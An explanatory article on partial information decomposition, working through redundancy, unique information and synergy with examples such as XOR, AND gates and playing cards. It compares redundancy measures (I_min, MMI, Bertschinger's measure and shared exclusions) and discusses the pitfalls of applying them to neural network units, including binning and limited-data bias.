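# Partial information decomposition inside neural networks, and how shared inputs and datasets distort it

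## What does partial information decomposition measure?

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method in information theory for splitting up the information that several variables, called sources, provide about another variable, called the target. Williams and Beer (2010) proposed the method in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* and distinguished three kinds of information. Redundancy is information that each source provides on its own. Unique information is information that only one source provides. Synergy is information that is available only when the sources are observed together.

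An example with letters, from Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, makes the difference easy to see. Someone sends an encrypted message in one letter and the instructions for decrypting it in another. Either letter alone leaves the recipient in the dark, and the two together convey the whole message, so the information is synergistic. If the sender instead writes the same plain message in both letters, the recipient can lose one of them and miss nothing, so the information is redundant. (With the message in one letter and a blank sheet in the other, it would be unique.)

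Researchers have applied the method to brains, gene regulation, labour markets and artificial neural networks. In a neural network, the sources are usually its components and the target is often its output. The decomposition is attractive here because it might show which components duplicate one another and which matter only in combination.

### Information in bits

Partial information decomposition builds on quantities that go back to Claude Shannon's 1948 work. The definitions below follow *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014).

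The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

The sum runs over all the values X can take, and p(x) is the probability of each. Because the logarithm has base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the suit of a card from a shuffled deck, with four equally likely values, has an entropy of 2 bits. The logarithm makes the entropies of independent events add up, so two separate fair coin tosses have a total entropy of 2 bits.

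The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about X for someone who knows Y. Subtracting it from the entropy gives the mutual information, which is the amount that Y reveals about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Learning whether a card is red or black cuts the uncertainty about its suit from 2 bits to 1, so the mutual information between colour and suit is 1 bit. Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, so it can detect relationships of any shape, whereas a correlation coefficient can miss those that are not roughly linear.

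Conditional mutual information is what Y reveals about X to someone who already knows a third variable, Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Suppose a player knows the colour of the card and asks whether it is a heart. The answer settles the suit if the card is red and adds nothing if it is black, so it provides 0.5 bits of information on average. It would provide 0.81 bits to a player who did not know the colour.

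All of these formulas require known probabilities. In practice, researchers estimate the probabilities from samples, and Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann warn that plugging in observed frequencies almost always biases the result.

### Two sources and a target

Call the sources A and B and the target Y. Write R for redundancy, U_A and U_B for the unique information of each source, and S for synergy. In the decomposition of Williams and Beer, the four parts satisfy three equations:

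I(A,B;Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S

I(A;Y) = R + U_A

I(B;Y) = R + U_B

In the top line, the four parts add up to everything that A and B jointly reveal about Y. In each of the other two lines, the information from a single source is the sum of a part also available from the other source and a part available only from that source. Synergy appears only in the top line because neither source provides it alone. The synergy of A and B about Y generally differs from the synergy of Y and B about A, so the choice of target matters.

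A further relation follows from these three. Take someone who already knows B. That person has R and U_B in hand, so learning A adds only the remaining two parts:

I(A;Y|B) = U_A + S

Wibral, Priesemann and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach*, use this relation to express older theories of what neurons compute in terms of the four parts. The relation also shows that conditional mutual information includes synergy as well as the information unique to A, though it is easily mistaken for a measure of unique information alone.

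### A copied bit and an exclusive-or

Two small examples show how the equations work. Both require the parts to be non-negative, as they are in Williams and Beer's own version of the method.

Let A be a fair bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let B and Y both be copies of it. Knowing A settles Y, so I(A;Y) = 1 bit. Knowing B also settles Y, so I(B;Y) = 1 bit. Knowing both is no better than knowing one, so I(A,B;Y) = 1 bit as well. The equations become:

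R + U_A + U_B + S = 1

R + U_A = 1

R + U_B = 1

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U_B + S = 0. Neither part can be negative, so both are zero. The third line then gives R = 1, and the second gives U_A = 0, so the whole bit is redundancy. In *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) argue in the same way that any two identical sources have no unique information and no synergy, whatever the target.

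Now let A and B be independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive-or (A XOR B), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

| A | B | Y = A XOR B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the two rows where A is 0, Y is 0 once and 1 once, so knowing A leaves Y as uncertain as before. The same holds where A is 1, so I(A;Y) = 0. By symmetry, I(B;Y) = 0. A and B together determine Y, so I(A,B;Y) = 1 bit. Since R + U_A = 0 and R + U_B = 0, the redundancy and both unique parts are zero, and S = 1 bit. A corresponds to the ciphertext in the encrypted letter example, and B to the key.

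### Three equations and four unknowns

The copy and the exclusive-or have unambiguous decompositions because they are extreme cases. Most cases do not, because the decomposition has "three equations and four unknowns" (Riedl and Rosas, 2026, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*).

The playing card example shows how much freedom the three equations leave. Suppose the target Y is the suit, A is the answer to "is it a heart?" and B is the colour. Then I(A;Y) = 0.81 bits, I(B;Y) = 1 bit and I(A,B;Y) = 1.5 bits. One solution has R = 0.31, U_A = 0.50, U_B = 0.69 and S = 0. Another has R = 0.81, U_A = 0, U_B = 0.19 and S = 0.50. Every value of R in between also gives a solution. The equations therefore allow zero synergy, even though some synergy seems intuitive because a player who hears both "red" and "not a heart" can conclude that the card is a diamond,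 which neither answer reveals alone.

What ordinary information theory does fix is the difference between redundancy and synergy. Subtract what A reveals to someone who knows B from what A reveals to someone who does not:

I(A;Y) − I(A;Y|B) = (R + U_A) − (U_A + S) = R − S

For the card this is 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits, whichever solution one prefers. The same quantity with its sign reversed, called interaction information, had already been in use for decades. It often came out negative, and it was hard to see what a negative amount of information could mean. Williams and Beer explained that interaction information combines synergy and redundancy, and is negative when there is more redundancy than synergy.

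A value of zero for R − S is easier to misread, because redundancy and synergy may both be absent or may be present in equal amounts. Halder and colleagues give a toy example of the second case, in which the target consists of three independent fair bits. Source A contains the first bit, the second bit, and the exclusive-or of the third bit and a random bit N. Source B contains the second bit and N. Under the definition of unique information they adopt, the first bit is unique to A, the second is redundant, and the third is synergistic, because recovering it requires both the exclusive-or from A and N from B. Redundancy and synergy are 1 bit each, so R − S is zero.

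To get separate values, researchers must add a fourth equation. They usually choose a formula for redundancy, called a redundancy measure, and find the other three parts by subtraction. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus on which to use, and some allow the parts to be negative.

The number of parts grows rapidly as sources are added, because the parts then include mixtures, such as information available either from A alone or from B and C together. With eight sources and one target, there are more than 5 × 10²² parts, so studies of large systems often analyze their components two at a time.

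### The units of a neural network

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its basic element is the neuron, which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation.

Language models also contain larger components. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens before it and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. Some models also contain experts, which are sub-networks that run for only some tokens, with only a few running for any given token. Here, "unit" means any component that an analyst treats as one source, whether a neuron, a group of neurons, an attention head or an expert.

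A unit's activation varies with the input, so recording it across a whole dataset gives a variable with a probability distribution, which is all that the equations require. Attention heads and experts output long lists of numbers, which an analyst may first have to condense. Riedl and Rosas describe a study in which the researchers recorded the overall magnitude (L2 norm) of each unit's output for each token, then decomposed the information in every pair of units.

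Such a calculation is observational, meaning that it uses activations recorded while the network runs undisturbed. Its results are nonetheless sometimes given a stronger interpretation. Halder and colleagues, who use a language model's written reasoning steps as sources instead of its units, describe the parts as what each step contributes to the final answer. "Contribute" ordinarily implies causation, but the equations contain only probabilities. Riedl and Rosas go further and propose synergy as a test of emergence, in which a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task.

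### The barometer and the storm

A drop in the mercury of a barometer often precedes a storm because a fall in air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) uses this example to explain a common cause, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. Once someone knows the air pressure, the barometer reading doesn't help them predict the storm. If the pressure falls and a faulty barometer doesn't register it, a storm is just as likely as if the barometer had worked.

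Some invented numbers connect this to the bits above. Suppose that the pressure falls on one day in five and that the barometer follows it perfectly. Storms come on 70% of the days when it falls and on 5% of the others, which makes 18% of days overall. A forecaster who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 0.70:

P(storm given reading = low) = 0.70

Now suppose that someone forces the reading down by hand each morning, whatever the weather. The reading no longer has any connection with the air pressure, and the chance of a storm is the same as on any other day:

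P(storm given do(reading = low)) = 0.18

The notation do(A = a) marks an intervention that sets the variable A to the value a, regardless of what would normally determine A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) adds that the intervention must not change the causal processes governing the other variables. Randomised drug trials are designed to intervene in this way. Researchers assign the drug by coin flip, so education and health insurance no longer affect who takes it, though they might still affect who recovers.

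With these numbers, the undisturbed barometer carries 0.27 bits of information about the storm, but forcing its reading up or down doesn't change the weather. If we add an identical barometer and take the two readings as sources and the storm as the target, the argument about copied bits again gives 0.27 bits of redundancy and zero for the other parts. The arithmetic is correct, and a forecaster could use either barometer, although neither helps cause the storm.

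In a neural network, the input can be a common cause of a unit's activity and the output, since both respond to it, directly or through other units. Partial information decomposition uses only the joint probabilities of the sources and target, and different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, as Liardi and colleagues point out. Finding that a unit has information about an output therefore doesn't by itself show that the unit helps produce that output.

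## How much does the answer depend on the definition of redundancy?

The same recordings can yield different amounts of redundancy and synergy depending on which redundancy measure is used. Four measures appear in work on neural networks: I_min, which Williams and Beer proposed along with partial information decomposition; minimum mutual information (MMI); the unique-information measure of Bertschinger and colleagues (2014); and shared exclusions.

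### Four redundancy measures

I_min starts from what a source reveals about one particular value of the target. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, write the information that A provides about the outcome Y = y as:

I(Y=y;A) = Σ p(a|y) [log₂ (1/p(y)) − log₂ (1/p(y|a))]

The bracket is the drop in surprise at the outcome y for someone who already knows that A = a. The sum averages this over the values of A that occur together with y. I_min takes the smaller of the two sources' values for each outcome, then averages over outcomes:

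R = Σ p(y) min{I(Y=y;A), I(Y=y;B)}

The reasoning is that two sources can't share more information about an outcome than the less informative of them has.

MMI applies the same idea to the averages, without looking at individual outcomes:

R = min{I(A;Y), I(B;Y)}

Barrett introduced MMI for Gaussian variables. For two Gaussian sources and a single Gaussian target, it agrees with I_min and with Bertschinger's measure. Liardi and colleagues attribute its popularity to this agreement. It is very easy to compute, but it never assigns any unique information to the less informative source. When the parts are non-negative, redundancy can't exceed either source's mutual information with the target, so MMI gives the largest possible redundancy. Since the difference R − S is fixed, it also gives the largest possible synergy.

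Bertschinger and colleagues start from unique information instead. Imagine that two people bet on Y, and that one sees only A and the other only B. If A has unique information about Y, there should be some bet on which the person who sees A can expect to win more. Their expected winnings depend on how A relates to Y and on how B relates to Y, but not on how A relates to B. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore consider every joint distribution Q that has the same probabilities for the pair (A,Y) and for the pair (B,Y) as the real one, and define:

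U_A = min over Q of I_Q(A;Y|B)

Since I(A;Y|B) = U_A + S and, on their account, U_A is the same for every Q, minimizing I(A;Y|B) over Q removes as much synergy as possible. Redundancy is then R = I(A;Y) − U_A.

Makkeh and colleagues proposed shared exclusions, which works on individual combinations of values. Suppose that A = a and B = b. Someone who sees only A knows that the statement "A = a or B = b" is true, and so does someone who sees only B. The redundancy is what this statement reveals about the outcome that actually occurred:

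R = Σ p(a,b,y) log₂ [p(y | A=a or B=b) / p(y)]

The statement rules out exactly those cases that both observations rule out, hence the name. Sometimes it makes the actual outcome look less likely, and the logarithm is then negative. If negative values dominate the average, the redundancy is also negative. Proponents interpret negative values as misinformation.

### The AND gate

Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let Y = A AND B, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. Y is therefore 1 with probability 1/4, and its entropy is:

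H(Y) = 3/4 × log₂ (4/3) + 1/4 × log₂ 4 = 0.311 + 0.500 = 0.811 bits

If A is 0, Y must be 0 and no uncertainty remains. If A is 1, Y is equal to B and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. These two cases are equally likely, so H(Y|A) = 0.5 and:

I(A;Y) = 0.811 − 0.500 = 0.311 bits

I(B;Y) is also 0.311 bits by symmetry. A and B together determine Y, so I(A,B;Y) = 0.811 bits. Substituting these values into the three equations for two sources gives U_A = U_B = 0.311 − R and S = 0.189 + R, where the choice of redundancy measure determines R.

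Under MMI, R is the smaller of I(A;Y) and I(B;Y), which are both 0.311 bits. I_min gives the same answer because A and B are equally informative about each value of Y. For Bertschinger's measure, consider a distribution Q in which A = B = 0 and Y = 0 with probability 1/2, A = B = 1 and Y = 0 with probability 1/4, and A = B = 1 and Y = 1 with probability 1/4. Q gives (A,Y) and (B,Y) the same probabilities as the original distribution. Since A and B are identical under Q, A adds no information about Y once B is known, so U_A = 0. All three measures therefore give 0.311 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy.

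In that calculation, the real inputs are independent, but Bertschinger's measure finds the redundancy between them using a distribution in which they are copies of each other. This illustrates a criticism reported by Liardi and colleagues, that the measure overestimates redundancy by inflating the correlation between the sources.

Shared exclusions gives a different result. When both inputs are 0, the statement "A = 0 or B = 0" raises the probability of Y = 0 from 3/4 to 1, which gives 0.415 bits. When both are 1, the statement "A = 1 or B = 1" raises the probability of Y = 1 from 1/4 to 1/3, which also gives 0.415 bits. When A is 0 and B is 1, the statement "A = 0 or B = 1" lowers the probability of Y = 0 from 3/4 to 2/3, which gives −0.170 bits, and the same happens with the inputs reversed. The redundancy is the average over the four cases, 0.123 bits. That leaves 0.189 bits of unique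 information for each source and 0.311 bits of synergy.

### Copying two bits

Now let the target be the pair of inputs, Y = (A,B). Each source provides 1 bit and together they provide 2, so U_A = U_B = 1 − R and S = R.

When A and B are independent fair coin tosses and the target is the pair (A, B), MMI gives R = 1. I_min also gives R = 1, because knowing the matching value of either A or B raises the probability of any of the four outcomes from 1/4 to 1/2, which is 1 bit. On either measure, the two tosses have 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information about the pair.

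Bertschinger's measure minimises over the joint distributions that share the same probabilities for (A,Y) and (B,Y). Here there is only one such distribution, because Y contains the values of both A and B. Someone who knows B still learns 1 bit about Y from A, and vice versa, so each source has 1 bit of unique information, and redundancy and synergy are zero.

Harder and colleagues used this example against I_min. A carries information about the first component of Y and B about the second, but I_min counts this information as shared because it compares amounts of information and ignores their content. They also varied the correlation between A and B from complete to none, and I_min stayed at 1 bit throughout. They proposed a requirement for any redundancy measure, which they called the identity property. It requires the redundancy to equal the mutual information between the sources when the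 target is a copy of both. A weaker version requires only that this redundancy be zero when the sources are independent.

The identity property is harder to justify than it first appears. If we rename the four outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4, the probabilities stay the same, but the target no longer has a first and a second component, and it becomes harder to say why the sources share nothing. When both bits are 0, each observation rules out two of the four outcomes, and both rule out one of the same outcomes. The shared-exclusions measure counts this overlap and gives 0.415 bits of redundancy.

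The table adds two examples from earlier, the exclusive-or and the playing card. Each entry gives redundancy first and synergy second, in bits.

| Measure | AND | Copy of two bits | Exclusive-or | Playing card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | 0.311, 0.500 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.561, 0.250 |
| MMI | 0.311, 0.500 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.811, 0.500 |
| Bertschinger | 0.311, 0.500 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.311, 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.123, 0.311 | 0.415, 0.415 | −0.585, 0.415 | 0.458, 0.146 |

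The four measures all give different decompositions for the card. MMI and Bertschinger's measure give the two extreme solutions of the three equations, so a researcher could report half a bit of synergy or none from the same deck. Even the exclusive-or is clearly pure synergy only if the parts must be non-negative. Under shared exclusions, each source has 0.585 bits of unique information about the output, which the negative redundancy cancels.

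### Source and mechanistic redundancy

The inputs of the AND gate are independent, yet three of the measures give the full 0.311 bits of redundancy. Some earlier authors held that independent sources can't have redundancy. Harder and colleagues disagreed, because a 0 on either input is enough to establish that the output is 0, so the two inputs provide some of the same information about the output. They called this mechanistic redundancy, since it comes from how the target is computed. Source redundancy comes from correlation between the sources.

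Their example with two dice shows both kinds of redundancy. The dice have faces numbered 0 to 5, and the target is α × (first die) + (second die), where α is a whole number from 1 to 6. When the dice are independent and α = 1, the target is an ordinary sum, and the two rolls provide some of the same information about it. This redundancy shrinks as α grows. At α = 6 every pair of rolls gives a different total, so the target is equivalent to a copy of both dice and the redundancy is zero. If the dice instead always land on the same face, the redundancy is about 2.58 bits (the entropy of one die) for every α. Harder and colleagues gave no rigorous definition of either kind, and noted that it isn't clear how to separate them in cases between these extremes. They committed to calling all of the redundancy mechanistic only when the sources are independent.

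Accepting mechanistic redundancy means accepting that redundancy can fall when the target becomes more detailed. Bertschinger's measure gives 0.311 bits for the AND gate and zero for a copy of both inputs, even though the copy determines the AND. Liardi and colleagues include a short proof that this is unavoidable if redundancy is never negative and independent sources have none about a copy of themselves. If adding detail to the target also never reduced redundancy, the redundancy about any function of two independent sources would have to be zero, and mechanistic redundancy couldn't exist.

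Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables*, tried to make the separation precise. They decompose the information three times, with each of the three variables taking a turn as the target. Write R_Y for the redundancy of A and B about Y, R_A for that of B and Y about A, and R_B for that of A and Y about B. Then:

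source redundancy = max{min[R_Y, R_A], min[R_Y, R_B]}

non-source redundancy = R_Y − source redundancy

R_A and R_B are each part of the mutual information between A and B, so source redundancy cannot exceed I(A;B). For the AND gate, I(A;B) = 0, so all 0.311 bits of redundancy are non-source. For the two identical barometers, the formula classifies all 0.27 bits of redundancy about the storm as source redundancy. Pica and colleagues also prove that any non-source redundancy comes with at least as much synergy.

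If source redundancy is positive, the sources must be correlated, and some of that correlation also carries information about the target. The converse, which Pica and colleagues also state, does not always hold. Two identical coins are perfectly correlated but have no redundancy of any kind about an unrelated third toss. The separation also doesn't show why the sources are correlated. One might influence the other, or both might respond to a common cause, as the barometers do.

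Non-source redundancy is no better evidence of a mechanism, because the formula uses only observed probabilities. Suppose someone chooses Y first, with a 1/4 chance that it is 1. If Y is 1, they set A and B to 1, and if Y is 0, they pick one of the other three input pairs at random. The probabilities are the same as those of the AND gate, so the non-source redundancy is still 0.311 bits, even though Y now determines the "inputs". Pica and colleagues equate non-source redundancy with mechanistic redundancy only in examples where the sources are known to generate the target, and they say that statistical measures can't quantify mechanistic redundancy when the causal structure is unknown.

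### The lattice for three or more sources

With more than two sources, each part of the decomposition is labeled by the groups of sources that provide the information. For three sources, the label 1·23 stands for information that is available from source 1 alone, and also from sources 2 and 3 together, but not from 2 or 3 alone. A label never includes a group that contains another of its groups. Adding 12 to a label that already has 1 would change nothing, since any information available from source 1 is also available from sources 1 and 2 together.

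The possible labels for three sources are:

- seven with a single group: 1, 2, 3, 12, 13, 23 and 123
- nine with two groups: 1·2, 1·3, 2·3, 1·23, 2·13, 3·12, 12·13, 12·23 and 13·23
- two with three groups: 1·2·3 and 12·13·23

Two, three and four sources give 4, 18 and 166 parts. The number of equations grows much more slowly, from 3 to 7 to 15, because there is one for each group of sources.

Williams and Beer arranged the labels in a lattice, a diagram that runs from information every source has on its own, at the bottom, to information that requires all of the sources together, at the top. A researcher finds each part by computing the redundancy for its label and subtracting all the parts below it, starting from the bottom.

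The choice of measure also determines how many sources can be decomposed and whether the parts can be negative. I_min and MMI give non-negative parts for any number of sources. Shared exclusions also works for any number, but some parts can be negative. Bertschinger's measure gives a full decomposition for only two sources, so it can't provide all 18 parts needed for three sources.

### Properties that no measure can combine

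Liardi and colleagues collect a series of theorems showing that some of the properties people want in a measure are incompatible, so a better measure may not settle these disagreements.

One inconsistency result goes back to Rauh and colleagues, and *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) strengthened it. For three or more sources, no measure can keep all parts non-negative, stay the same when outcomes are renamed, and also give zero redundancy when the target is a copy of two independent sources. For example, let the sources be two independent fair bits, A and B, and their exclusive-or, C, and let the target be all three together. Any two sources are independent and determine the third, so the target is a copy of any two of them, up to renaming. Each pair must then have zero redundancy. Each source provides 1 bit about the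 target, so with no overlap the three provide 3 bits. But the target has an entropy of only 2 bits, so the remaining parts would have to add up to −1 bit.

The target chain rule causes problems even with two sources. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, so we can add up information about a compound target one component at a time. If redundancy obeyed the same rule, the redundancy about (Y₁,Y₂) would be the redundancy about Y₁ plus the redundancy about Y₂ given Y₁, and the order of the components wouldn't matter. One example again uses independent fair bits A and B, with Z = A XOR B and the target (A,Z).

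If we take Z first, the redundancy is zero because neither source alone has any information about Z. Once Z is known, A and B determine each other, which adds 1 bit of redundancy about A, for a total of 1 bit. If we take A first, the redundancy is zero because B has no information about A. Once A is known, source A is constant and provides no further information, so the total is zero. Liardi and colleagues show that this conflict between the two orders follows from the original Williams and Beer axioms, which include the requirement that adding a source never increases redundancy. Matthias and colleagues proved it independently under slightly weaker assumptions.

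Shared exclusions satisfies the target chain rule, which its negative values make possible. It gives −0.585 + 1 = 0.415 bits starting with Z, and 0.415 + 0 = 0.415 bits starting with A. The drawback is that adding a source can increase redundancy.

Suppose a researcher already knows source C and wants to split up what A and B add. One way is to decompose all three sources, discard the parts that C provides, and regroup the rest. Another is to fix C at each of its values, decompose A and B alone, and average the results. Gutknecht (2026) proves in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* that with three or more sources, no measure with non-negative parts makes the two procedures agree in every case. They agree under shared exclusions but not under I_min. Someone studying two attention heads while holding a third fixed would therefore have to specify the procedure as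 well as the measure.

Liardi and colleagues advise researchers to choose a measure by asking what independent sources ought to provide and whether negative parts would make sense in their application. They also recommend checking that the measure suits the type of variable and that small errors in the estimated probabilities can't cause large jumps in the result. Bertschinger's measure satisfies 16 of the properties they examined, more than any other measure.

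### Averages that need no redundancy measure

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon invariants*, avoid the choice by computing only those combinations of parts that ordinary entropies determine. They define two averages. The degree of redundancy of a part is the number of sources that can each provide it alone. Its degree of vulnerability is the number of sources that it can't do without. Averaged over all the information that the sources X₁, …, Xₙ have about Y, these are:

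average degree of redundancy = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y)

average degree of vulnerability = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y | all other sources) / I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Y)

The formula for redundancy works because I(Xᵢ;Y) includes all the information about Y that source i can provide on its own, so the sum counts information three times if three sources can each provide it. The number of entropies to compute grows only linearly with the number of sources, so the method can handle whole layers of a network.

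Gutknecht and colleagues trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and rounded the neurons' activations to eight levels. Across three successive layers of five neurons each, the average degree of redundancy about the correct label increased with depth, and the average degree of vulnerability decreased. In networks they trained to compress and reconstruct images of faces, narrower middle layers had less redundancy and more vulnerability. Gutknecht and colleagues suggest that a layer with spare capacity encodes its information more redundantly.

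The averages do not determine the size of any individual part. For the AND gate, the average degree of redundancy is 0.622/0.811 = 0.77. For the copy of two bits it is 1, which is consistent with both Bertschinger's answer of 2 bits of unique information and the I_min answer of 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. With two sources, the two averages always add up to 2, and together with the total information they determine only the difference R − S. With more sources, an average degree of redundancy above 1 shows that some information is available from more than one source only if we assume that all the parts are non-negative.

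## How is the decomposition applied inside a neural network?

Besides choosing a redundancy measure, a researcher has to decide what counts as a part of the network, which variable to use as the target and what timescale to study. Riedl and Rosas point out that the theory also leaves these choices open.

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, used networks small enough to make the whole procedure easy to follow. Each network had two layers of ten neurons and learned either to copy the first of two input bits or to compute their exclusive-or. The analysis went as follows:

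1. Choose the units. Proca and colleagues took the neurons of one layer, two at a time.
2. Choose the target. They used the next layer, treating all of its activations together as one variable.
3. Run the trained network on a dataset with its weights fixed, and record every activation for every input.
4. Reduce the activations to a few values. They divided the range from 0 to 5 into three bins.
5. Count how often each combination of values occurs, and use these frequencies as probabilities to compute I(A;Y), I(B;Y) and I(A,B;Y).
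6. Apply a redundancy measure. They used MMI and repeated the analysis with I_min.
7. Average over pairs. Ten neurons make 45 pairs.

They also divided each part by the total information, so their results are shares rather than bits. When synergy's share rises, the share of redundancy or unique information has to fall.

Working with pairs avoids the enormous number of parts in a decomposition of a whole layer, but it can mislead. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, object that pairs miss any synergy among three or more units. For example, if Y is the exclusive-or of three independent bits, no two of the bits together give any information about Y. Ehrlich and colleagues also object that information can look synergistic within a pair when a single unit outside the pair provides it. Some researchers instead compute a single number,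 such as the O-information, which gives the net balance of redundancy and synergy across many units but doesn't separate the two.

### A network with two hidden neurons

The calculation is short enough to do by hand for a network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons, A = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and B = max(0, x₂ − x₁). The output is Y = A + B, and the four possible input pairs are equally likely.

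| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is the exclusive-or of the inputs, and its entropy is 1 bit. When A is 1, Y must be 1. When A is 0, which happens for three inputs out of four, Y is 1 with probability 1/3 and 0.918 bits of uncertainty remain. That gives H(Y|A) = 3/4 × 0.918 = 0.689 and:

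I(A;Y) = 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits

I(B;Y) equals I(A;Y) by symmetry, and A and B together determine Y, so I(A,B;Y) = 1 bit. Under MMI, the two neurons have 0.311 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.689 bits of synergy.

With the input bits as sources, the same output gave 1 bit of synergy and nothing else. The network and target were unchanged, so the difference comes from the choice of sources.

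### The label, the output or a later activation

In studies of image classifiers, the target is often the correct label. The parts then describe what an observer could learn about that label from the units' activations. The network may not use this information. Suppose a network labels every handwritten 4 and 9 as a 9, although one of its units has one activation for 4s and another for 9s. On a dataset with equal numbers of 4s and 9s, this unit has 1 bit of information about the correct label but none about the network's output, which is always 9.

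Taking the output as the target removes this problem, but a neuron can still help an observer predict the output without affecting it. For example, we could add a third neuron, C, to the small network above, with the same activation as A and an outgoing weight of zero, so that it can't affect Y. Since C matches A on every input, B and C have 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.689 bits of synergy about Y, just as B and A do.

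A third option for the target is a later activation, such as the next layer in the experiments of Proca and colleagues. This target also captures information irrelevant to the task. In the networks that copied the first input bit, the first hidden layer still carried some information about the second bit, which would not have shown up with the correct answer as the target. Neuron C would cause the same problem with this target, because the small network's output is the next layer.

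Some studies use the units' own activity as the target. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) studies networks that store patterns. The target is a single neuron's output, and one of the sources is the signal from the other neurons. The paper proposes training neurons to maximize redundancy, so it uses the decomposition to design a learning rule rather than to explain a trained network.

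### Binning, noise and fitted distributions

Without the binning in step 4, the information can be meaningless. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. If activations are continuous, two different images will almost never give a neuron exactly the same activation. In principle, the exact activation of a single neuron would then be enough to identify any image, and therefore its label.

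For ten equally common digits, every neuron would therefore have the full log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information about the label. Any two neurons would have 3.32 bits of redundancy and no unique information or synergy, if the parts are non-negative. The same would be true of a network with random weights. If the target is also continuous, the mutual information is usually infinite.

Binning gives finite values that vary from neuron to neuron, but these values depend on the bins. With three equal bins between 0 and 5, activations of 0.2 and 0.4 fall in the same bin. If the next layer multiplies them by 10, they become 2 and 4, which fall in different bins. The binned activations then seem to gain information about the input from one layer to the next, which can't happen with the real activations because processing a signal never adds such information.

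Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used binned activations in an influential 2017 study of how networks learn. Later researchers showed that the results did not estimate the networks' actual mutual information. According to Ehrlich and colleagues, the results at best described how activations cluster.

One way to make the mutual information well defined is to add random noise to every activation. Ehrlich and colleagues instead trained networks that round each neuron's output to one of four or eight values, which also makes it well defined. Because later layers receive only the rounded values, the mutual information can't increase from layer to layer.

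Other researchers fit a continuous distribution to the activations, usually a Gaussian one. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is:

I(X;Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

If two variables are jointly Gaussian, a correlation of 0.5 between them gives 0.21 bits of mutual information. Fitting a Gaussian requires far less data than counting combinations of bins, but it uses only the correlations between variables. The exclusive-or of two independent fair bits is uncorrelated with either bit, so a Gaussian fit would give 0 bits of information where there is 1 bit of synergy. Proca and colleagues used a more flexible version, the Gaussian copula, only for networks with continuous inputs. It allows each variable its own distribution but still describes the relationships between variables by correlations.

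### Limited data look like synergy

Step 5 treats observed frequencies as the true probabilities. In a finite sample, the frequencies are usually more uneven than the probabilities, which makes the estimated entropy too low. For a variable with K possible values and N independent samples, the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits.

The effect on mutual information follows from another way of writing it:

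I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Write |X| and |Y| for the numbers of values that X and Y can take. The pair (X,Y) can take |X| × |Y| values, so its entropy has the largest shortfall, and it is the one with the minus sign. Combining the three shortfalls gives an estimate of mutual information that is too high by about:

bias = (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N ln 2)

Suppose that A, B and Y have nothing to do with one another, and that a researcher records 10,000 samples and sorts each variable into ten bins. All the mutual informations should be zero. For one source, the bias is:

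9 × 9 / (20,000 × 0.693) = 0.006 bits

The two sources together have 100 possible combinations, so their bias is:

99 × 9 / (20,000 × 0.693) = 0.064 bits

From these figures, MMI gives 0.006 bits of redundancy and 0.058 bits of synergy. Any other measure that doesn't allow negative redundancy gives at least 0.053 bits of synergy. Averaging over thousands of pairs doesn't cancel the error, because it tends to have the same sign in every pair.

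Using three bins per variable reduces the bias for the pair to about 0.001 bits, but this describes the activations more coarsely. Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, estimated the bias by shuffling the data at random many times to break any real relationship and recalculating each quantity. They then subtracted the average result from the original estimate.

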